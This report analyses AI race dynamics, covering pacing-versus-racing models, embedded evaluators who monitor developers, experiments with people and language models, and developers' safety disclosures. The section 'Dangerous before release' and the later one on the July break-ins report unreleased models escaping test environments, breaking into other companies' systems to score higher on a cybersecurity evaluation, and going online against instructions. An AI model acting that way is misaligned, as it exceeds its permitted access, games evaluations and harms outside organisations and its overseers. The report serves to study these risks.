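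A firm's profit grows at rate α if it races while its rival stands still, and shrinks at rate β if it stands still while its rival races. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β when both race.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate r of 3. Suppose also that the hazard is 0.9 whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, and that both firms start exactly on it. If both pace forever, their profits grow at 0.5 and they face no hazard, so each firm's future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, per unit of its initial profit rate. If both race forever, profits grow at 1, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so each firm gets 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345. Racing also carries a 59 percent chance of disaster in the first unit of time.

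Both firms would therefore prefer to pace together. Whether they do depends on what each expects the other to do.

### How much danger it takes

A firm that paces instead of racing slows down by 1 − g and, if it is the leader, avoids the hazard. The profit growth it gives up depends on its rival. If the rival slows down too, the firm's profit growth falls by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival races, the firm's profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, because it loses the growth from the progress it forgoes while the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. These two losses are the cutoffs in the main theorem.

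| Hazard | In the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 1/2.3, or 0.43, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing. Either firm can guarantee itself at least 0.43, whatever its rival does. A firm that races from the threshold is always at least level with its rival, so the rival can't add to the danger, and if the rival goes slower, the firm earns even more. No promise or threat from the rival could therefore make the firm pace forever.

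Between 0.5 and 1.0, the firms are in something like the stag hunt described earlier. Above 1.0, a leader does better by keeping to a slower pace, even if a follower is racing to catch up.

That last result is less reassuring for firms that are exactly level. If one of them races, it determines the danger, so the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down. Racing fails as a Markov perfect equilibrium above 1.0 only because of positions where one firm is ahead and can control the danger.

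When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold equally valuable. In their version of the example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 per unit of distance, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9.

### The leader that waits

A firm using the racing strategy always goes at full speed. In the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race until they reach the threshold, then follow it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level, and the leader chooses whether to wait or keep its lead.

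A leader can do better by letting its rival catch up if the rival then slows down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. The leader paces at 0.5 while the rival races at 1, so they are level after 0.2 units of time. If both pace from then on, the leader's payoff is about 0.370, compared with 0.345 from racing immediately. But if the rival would keep racing after drawing level, the leader would have to start racing again too, and its payoff would be only 0.340.

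A bigger lead makes waiting less attractive, because the leader has more to give up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the model's formulas imply that a leader on the threshold waits only if its lead is less than about 0.29, and otherwise races forever. In the one-shot race models, a large lead made the leader safer, because it could be careful and still win. This model has no finish line, and the lead itself earns the extra profit. A leader on the threshold paces regardless of the size of its lead only above the upper cutoff.

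Pacing is much harder to begin once firms are above the threshold, because while they pause they face the same hazard as if they raced, and their profits don't grow. In the example, two evenly matched firms pause only if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold, which means a wait of at most about 0.12 units of time.

If the hazard rises gradually from zero at the threshold, the first steps above it carry little danger, so a leader may race a little further before starting to wait.

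### Why faster safety progress helps

Raising g lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that follows a fast-moving threshold gives up little growth. At g = 0.75 the cutoffs are 0.25 and 0.5, so a hazard of 0.9 is above both and pacing is the only outcome. At g = 0.05 they are 0.95 and 1.9, so the same hazard is below both and racing is the only outcome.

If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the firms take longer to get far above it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the first as long as the hazard doesn't grow at an increasing rate. But because of this effect, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. With the example's α, β and r, this happens when the hazard starts at zero and rises at a constant rate of less than 4 per unit of distance.

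A greater hazard directly favours pacing. A safety finding that only makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold could therefore end pacing, while one that makes the threshold rise faster encourages it. If a technique cut the hazard in the example from 0.9 to 0.4, both firms would switch from pacing, which carried no risk, to racing, with a 33 percent chance of disaster in the first unit of time.

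Patience matters when the hazard rises during a race, because the worst danger comes late and patient firms give it more weight. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs.

### Could threats do better?

The strategies above ignore who broke the pace, and firms might cooperate more if they remembered. The simplest way to do this is a *grim trigger*, where both firms pace until either stops pacing, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. In the example, that again requires a hazard of at least 0.5, so the threat doesn't extend pacing to lower hazards.

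Low danger rules out every kind of cooperation if r plus the effective hazard also exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 when α = 2 and β = 1. Each firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff, so any arrangement has to give the two firms together at least twice that amount. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, delay costs them more than it saves. They might still raise their joint profits by letting one firm get far ahead, since a firm's profits grow fastest when its rival stands still, but when this condition holds, heavy discounting makes such distant gains too small. Racing together then gives the largest possible total, so any other outcome would leave at least one firm with less than it could guarantee itself. The example, with r = 3, doesn't meet the condition. Permanent pacing still fails there at low hazards, but the proof does not exclude other arrangements.

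When firms are patient and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, one such arrangement is to take turns. One firm races while the other waits, and each gets more than it would from pacing. But the first turn already takes the leading firm above the threshold, so cooperation that raises profits is not necessarily safe.

When danger is high, there is a limit to how bad any equilibrium can be. A firm that pauses leaves its rival in control of the danger, and because the rival wants to avoid disaster for its own sake, the paused firm is guaranteed a minimum payoff. Knowing this, the rival can also count on a better payoff from pausing at an earlier stage, and the same reasoning applies to each stage before that. If the resulting minimum is higher than the value of a race, no equilibrium can have both firms racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh use the same minimum to cap the probability of disaster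 by any given date, although their proof requires g above one half and r above α.

### How long can a firm race in secret?

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suppose that a rival sees a model only after a fixed lag L, when the firm deploys it. They also assume that profits and danger begin at deployment.

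Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing, and races forever once it sees otherwise. A firm that starts racing in secret then has L units of time before its rival responds. It builds a lead of (1 − g)L and never loses it, because afterwards both firms go at full speed. With a constant hazard of 0.9, its payoff from doing this is

0.4167 − 0.0718 × exp(−2.4L).

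A developer that races in secret gets a payoff of 0.345 if its rival finds out immediately, the same as in an open race. If the rival never finds out, the payoff is 0.4167, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing. Secret racing and pacing give equal payoffs when the lag before discovery is about 0.61, so pacing lasts only if rivals discover secret racing sooner than that. At this lag, the secret racer's lead makes its later profits about 36 percent higher than if both had raced from the start.

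The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

The threat to race if a rival cheats has to be believable. After detecting cheating, a firm that held back by one unit of capability would lose 2 from the logarithm of its profit but reduce its cumulative hazard by at most 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so it would race. Above a hazard of 1.0 the threat would not be believable, but the firms no longer need it, because pacing is then the best reply to a rival that always paces. Joint racing also remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, so a short lag makes pacing possible but not certain.

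When rivals try to keep to a slower pace, faster detection only reduces the temptation to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh found that when firms stop for good, it could also tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival had stopped.

The model leaves the unit of time open, so the 0.61 can't be read as months. If the unit were a year, r = 3 would make a profit one year away worth only 5 percent of the same profit today, which is far too impatient for most companies. With a discount rate of 30 percent a year, a hazard of 20 percent a year, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1.8, pacing holds for lags up to nearly six months. If the hazard were 15 percent a year, the limit would be about three months. Rivalry is fierce in both cases, since racing for a year multiplies a firm's profit by about seven if its rival stands still, but by only 1.2 if both race. These rates are also invented, but they suggest that an ordinary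 gap between training a model and releasing it could be long enough to stop pacing from holding.

### What an outside evaluator could change

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag, without releasing models any sooner, by giving an outside evaluator access to their internal work. If the evaluator tells the rival about secret racing after a week, the rival can start racing then, and L in the formula becomes one week. A firm can gain from letting itself be watched, because its rival then has less reason to fear being cheated.

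In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls such "embedded evaluators" the key step in making any promise to keep to a slower pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has since given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

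An earlier METR review of Anthropic shows how much a rival might miss by watching only public releases. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR identified three unreleased models, the first of which had finished training in July 2026. The review ran until late October, so that model had stayed internal for about three months or more. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed over a year. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate had hardly changed.

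The review also shows that one way evaluators can fall short as monitors is by reporting late. METR collected data for about 11 weeks and published in early November, so a rival relying on the report would have learned about events in mid-August nearly three months late. That delay would use up almost the whole permissible lag in the yearly example with a 15 percent hazard. Continuous access helps only if the evaluators also report continuously. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, and one of them, Apollo Research, plans two reports from a four-month assessment.

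The other is redaction. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's cuts to the METR report by saying that explaining the speedup would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (his full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a good reason to hide findings that would help others build more capable models. A rival can check the pace without them if it knows how capable the internal models are and how fast they are improving. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR as saying that the redactions also limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. An evaluator might get around this by announcing only whether a company's best internal model was within an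 agreed limit.

Evaluators may also miss things. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners. How much this matters depends on the hazard. Suppose an evaluator either catches secret racing at once or never does, and the rival has no other source of information. The formulas imply that at a hazard of 0.9, a 23 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a firm. At 0.6, where secret racing is more profitable, the chance would have to be 83 percent.

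Companies also control much of the arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the access is voluntary and that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already does other business with the company. Voluntary access may be less of a weakness than it seems, because if a company sent the evaluators home in order to race, its rivals would notice and could respond by racing too. An evaluator that deferred to the company would be a worse problem, because the deference would go unnoticed.

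Cheating has to be detected quickly at both firms, because each firm's temptation to cheat depends on how long its own racing stays hidden. This is feasible at least among American companies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a trial assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Dangerous before release

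The lag calculation assumes that a model creates no danger until its developer deploys it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two incidents disclosed in July 2026 that contradict this. In one, models that OpenAI was testing, including one it had not released, escaped their test environment and broke into a database belonging to the company Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model got onto the internet against instructions and posted its benchmark results.

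If internal models are as dangerous as deployed ones, secret racing becomes less attractive, because the firm faces the danger before it earns anything. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing in secret indefinitely would then be worth at most 0.345 at any lag, so pacing would be better even if the rival were slow to notice. This depends on the firm recognising the danger, since a firm that believes its test environments are secure would still rely on the original calculation, which makes secret racing look more attractive.

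### Two firms and a threshold nobody moves

Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them. If he is right, modeling only two firms is a reasonable simplification. But pacing makes the leaders easier to catch. A follower can't close the gap while they race, because they are already moving at the maximum speed of 1. If they slow to 0.5, a follower at full speed gains 0.5 per unit of time and closes a gap of 0.3 in 0.6 units.

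The pacing strategy allows for this, because it assumes the follower will slow down once it draws level. A newcomer that thinks the danger is exaggerated might not slow down. Until it arrives, the two leaders still control the danger, but they are pacing ahead of a rival that will never cooperate, so they have to apply the higher cutoff. In the example, a leader that expects such a rival would continue pacing only if the hazard is above 1.0. Once the newcomer passes the threshold, the leaders can't restore safety by holding back. Rivals that want to pace therefore need a way to keep others from entering or to bring them into the arrangement, and private firms have few lawful means of keeping others out.

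The model also assumes that safety progress happens by itself. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose how much to spend on safety. Giving every firm more resources in that model always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms. If firms could raise g by funding safety research, pacing would give them a commercial reason to do it. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the value of pacing from 0.40 to 0.44 for each firm, while the value of racing under a constant hazard doesn't change. But the rival would get the same benefit without paying for it, so each firm would still spend less than would be best for the two together.

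Safety progress may also depend on capabilities. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because AI systems were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, whereas current systems provide plenty of useful evidence. If he is right, the threshold might rise more slowly when firms hold capabilities back, and a long pause would improve safety less than the model predicts.

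The assumption that everyone can see the threshold is probably the hardest to satisfy. Researchers can compare two models' test scores, but no test shows how capable a model can be before current safety methods stop working. If one firm thinks the threshold is higher than its rival does, it could advance to a level it considers safe and its rival could think it had cheated. Under a grim trigger, that would start a permanent race. Even if both firms agree on the threshold, they could both be wrong. In the example, two equally advanced firms that discover they are 0.1 above the real threshold would keep racing, because waiting is worthwhile only up to 0.06 above it.

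A more forgiving response than a grim trigger would reduce the danger of racing by mistake, but would also weaken the penalty for cheating. Firms could instead agree in advance on a measurable stand-in for the threshold, such as a set of safety tests that a model must pass before its developer trains a stronger one. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and would need government support. In the model, firms keep to a slower pace without any agreement, by watching and responding to each other, but they can do this only because both can use the threshold to work out how fast to go.

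## Do people and AI models race as the theory predicts?

Most of the models so far assume that developers work out their best replies in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that developers try something and then copy whoever earns more. Two experiments published in 2026 use versions of that paper's race, one with people and the other with AI models.

### How unsafe play spreads by copying

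In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs more and moves it one step forward, while playing unsafe moves it s steps. The first to finish wins a prize. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its own earnings, and one that plays unsafe half the time has half that probability. Developers race in pairs drawn from a large population. Each always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or follows a conditional strategy that starts safe and then repeats the rival's last move. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other earns, the more likely the developer is to copy the other's strategy.

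In a short race, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Suppose s = 1.5. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish sooner, so each earns 0.75(1 − p) of a prize in the same time. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 1.5(1 − p), and the safe one gets almost nothing. If p is above 1 − 1/s, or about 0.33, everyone does better when all are safe. But when half the population is safe and half unsafe, safe developers earn 0.25 on average and unsafe ones earn 1.125(1 − p). Unsafe play therefore spreads from an even split if p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, copying leaves everyone worse off than if all were safe.

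Copying can also determine which outcome a stag hunt reaches. At p = 0.7, for example, the race is a stag hunt, and copying favours unsafe play because unsafe developers earn 0.34 on average in the evenly mixed population, while safe ones still earn 0.25.

Han and colleagues find that this happens over a wider range when there are more competitors, since a larger group is more likely to include a developer who is always unsafe and wins. If the prize is very distant, safe and conditional strategies become prevalent. When the risk is small, developers may even be more cautious than is good for them.

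Copying is a questionable model of how AI developers learn about catastrophe, because there are only a few leading developers and nobody can learn from a disaster that ends the race for all of them.

### What people did

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a version of this race that 340 people completed online between June 2024 and July 2025. Each participant ran a company that raced against another participant's. A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. In each round, the players earned 1 unit of play money each if both moved safely and 2 each if both moved unsafely. If only one made an unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

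The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The table shows expected earnings in units for players who never change their move.

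| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice between always playing safe and always playing unsafe is a stag hunt. But a player who can change moves can beat an always-safe rival by half a step by playing unsafe once and safe from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this strategy carries a 10 percent risk and yields about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. When conditional strategies are included, unsafe play is the equilibrium at 10 and 60 percent, while at 90 percent the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival.

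People did not race as the theory predicts. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. For those three risk levels, the evolutionary model predicts about 99, 98 and 2 percent if players reliably copy whoever earns more. Its predictions are closer to the data if copying depends only weakly on earnings and players change strategy at random more often. That isn't strong support for the model, because players who chose almost at random would also be unsafe about half the time.

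The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People weren't more cautious at 90 percent than at 60, and their attitude to risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, didn't predict how often they played unsafe. The researchers added the 10 percent group only after seeing the first results. That group played unsafe more often, but the difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and it wasn't statistically significant in the regressions that account for who took part. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

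### Copying the rival and falling behind

The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after their planned tests failed. The table gives estimates from their fullest regression for a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing unsafe.

| Circumstance | Chance of an unsafe move | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The rival was unsafe in the last round, the player safe | 65% | 0.002 |
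| The player is one step further behind, after both were safe | 57% | 0.048 |
| The player was unsafe in the first round | 55% | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

(A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if there were none.)

The rival's last move is the strongest of the three, and it matters even when the gap between the players is the same. This fits poorly with models like Fudenberg and Koh's main pacing model, in which a past breach matters only through the lead it created. But the evidence is weaker in another regression, of a preregistered type, that accounts for each pair's general tendency to play unsafe. In that regression, a rival's unsafe move raises a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to only 57 percent, with a p-value just above 0.05. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. The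 regression could also understate copying, since two people who copied each other throughout would look like such a pair.

The experiment gives only limited evidence that players who are behind take more risks than players who are ahead, though the paper's title suggests a stronger result. The effect is not statistically significant if the regression leaves out first-round choices, and it applies only after both players have been safe. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate reverses, and players who are ahead are slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

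Even a reliable correlation would not establish causation, because the players' own choices produced the gaps and the earlier moves. An experimenter could fix this by giving one player a random head start, or by having a computer play the rival and make unsafe moves at random times.

### What AI models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same game, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The other five, from OpenAI and Google, are small or fast models designed to be cheap to run, although the paper's subtitle calls the group "frontier" models.

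Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The next table shows averages over the whole race, broken down by maximum risk, for the five models with published breakdowns.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
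| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, but none cut unsafe play nearly as sharply at 90 percent risk as the theory predicts. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, was unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it was nearly always safe at 60 percent risk too. At each risk level, it almost always made the choice that earns more when both players make it. It might have done much worse against a stranger, who could have beaten it with one unsafe move.

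GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one. The main difference is that people's behaviour varies more than that of most of the models. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of moves from the players' first five rounds, and found eleven groups. People appeared in all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. People are moderate on average because cautious and reckless individuals balance out.

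When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of very cautious, the models' unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But people's own risk tolerance, measured by the gamble they chose, had almost no correlation with how often they played unsafe.

Adding players had no clear effect. The study tested races of three, four and five players, but only with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. These results don't refute the prediction that larger groups are less safe, because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

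It is also unclear how well the seven main models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Presenting the same game through a different story raised its rate of unsafe play from zero to as much as a third. The main models may have understood the game better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

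A study of AI models can't show how a company would behave. The model has no investors, employees or legal duties, and it plays the part a prompt gives it. The study is more relevant to a company that lets AI agents make some of its development decisions. The result could then depend heavily on which model the company used and how it worded the instructions, and two rivals using the same model might behave alike. People playing for £2 are also in a very different position from a company's board, but their choices at least show how people respond to the incentives.

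### What role-playing adds

Role-playing exercises give participants more of the choices that real developers have. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Typically, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly divides its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything. A facilitator then decides what happens.

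The facilitators report that races were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged and then came under strain, and that cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These patterns fit the models' emphasis on whether agreements last. They are weak evidence of how real races would go, because they come from three senior facilitators' recollections of a game designed to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The sessions also did not compare groups that differed in only one respect, such as whether teams could inspect each other.

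*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario in which participants advise the US government during an AI crisis, so its results are not evidence of how rival developers respond to each other.

### Testing shared risk, disclosure and halting

Neither experiment tests a disaster that harms everyone, which is the main subject of the models. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and a player who loses the race is completely safe. The players also have nothing to disclose, because both know the maximum risk and see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round. They can't halt either, since even a safe move takes them forward.

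Small changes to the game could fill these gaps. To test shared risk, an experimenter could give each player 100 units at the start and let the winner's setback wipe out both players' units. Without the starting sum, a losing player would have almost nothing to lose. Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and the rival always plays unsafe. If the risk is private, a player expects 105 units from always playing safe and 67 from always playing unsafe. If the risk is shared, safe play yields only 42 units, while unsafe play still yields 67. Sharing the risk should therefore make people *more* likely to match an unsafe rival, because their own caution no longer protects them.

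To test disclosure, an experiment must give one player information that the other lacks. For example, the maximum risk could be equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, with only one player told which, and each player choosing a single move for the whole race. If the other player learns nothing about the risk, their best choice is to play unsafe. In one group, the informed player could prove what the risk is, while in another they could only send a message about it. Proof of a 90 percent risk could lead both to play safe. An unproven message should fail, because a player who knows that the risk is 10 percent could raise their expected earnings from 61 to 109 by sending a false warning that persuades the other to play safe. If people believed such messages anyway, honest warnings between developers might work better than the theory suggests.

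Testing whether players halt would require a different race, in which earnings and a shared risk of disaster both grow until the two players stop. The experimenter could vary how many rounds pass before one player learns that the other has stopped, and whether a player who has stopped can start again. Some participants could also face a computer that never stops, and everyone would know how common such rivals are. This experiment would test Fudenberg and Koh's surprising prediction that, when trust is low, learning somewhat sooner that the other player has stopped can make players less likely to stop. Detecting a difference as small as the one between the 10 and 60 percent groups would require roughly 140 people per group, and more if partners' choices influence each other.

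## What have AI developers disclosed, and when have they agreed to slow down?

Real developers have faced the choices that these experiments left out. They have published warnings about their own systems, promised to halt under certain conditions and, at least once, paused. But a company can say it would slow down without committing to do so, or sign a safety commitment and continue development at the same pace.

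### What developers reveal

Developers sometimes announce what a model can do before they release it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports.

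These announcements fit the one-shot race models, in which a developer far ahead of its rival wants the rival to know it. But both companies also had reason to impress investors, so the announcements don't confirm those models. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that both had filed confidentially to go public.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi finds that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, often contain things embarrassing for the companies or alarming for everyone else. This is some evidence that companies don't report only their best results. But Zvi doubts that a law could make such reports hard to game. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic wrote one for the state while keeping a separate policy.

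Rivals also share some information directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This resembles the pact, discussed earlier, to share only safety findings. Because the exchanges are private, outsiders can't tell whether members share their most important evidence or only what they lose little by sharing.

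Developers can also share information with the US government. Newsday (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 letting federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. The framework for these reviews is confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. A confidential review could help the government prepare for a dangerous capability, as O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but it can't reassure a rival that doesn't know what the reviewers look for.

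Developers keep most of what they know about their internal models to themselves. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but without revealing what the company removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and those in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. So a rival usually learns about an internal model when the developer announces it, when an evaluator reports on it or when something goes wrong.

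### How the July break-ins became known

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has since reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own.

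This may only resemble unravelling, in which one company's voluntary disclosure makes the others' silence suspicious. OpenAI may not have been able to stay silent, because its agents had broken into other companies, which could have found the evidence and published it themselves.

OpenAI was less open about what happened before the break-ins. In late September, a New York Times investigation revealed that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). An internal warning leaves no evidence outside the company, so it is much easier to hide than a break-in.

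OpenAI also had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that he would prefer to have one and that OpenAI was not the only company without one. Until companies have such policies, a month with no reported incidents could mean that none occurred or that nobody disclosed them.

### Promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies, and it has not yet stopped competing with any rival.

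In the race models, keeping this promise makes sense for a developer with low enmity, meaning one that values a rival's safe win almost as much as its own. The charter shows that OpenAI once wanted to be seen as such a developer, but not that it would give up a valuable business today.

Company safety frameworks contain more specific conditions. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models and a pause in training if the safeguards fell behind. Other leading companies then wrote similar frameworks, but all of these companies can change their own rules.

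Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early case. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, but without the detailed ASL-4 warning tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original policy, and that the current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4.

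OpenAI and Anthropic later made their safety commitments depend on what their competitors did. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to train a model only if it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company instead promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

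This condition closely resembles a result from Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a leader is much more willing to pause alone than a laggard is. The resemblance is not strong evidence for the model, since a company could choose the same wording if it expected the condition to apply only rarely.

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. These statements are weaker still as commitments. They fit a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. But even a developer that plans to race gains when its rival halts, so a developer has a reason to say it would join a pause whether or not it means it.

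### The campaign to pace the frontier

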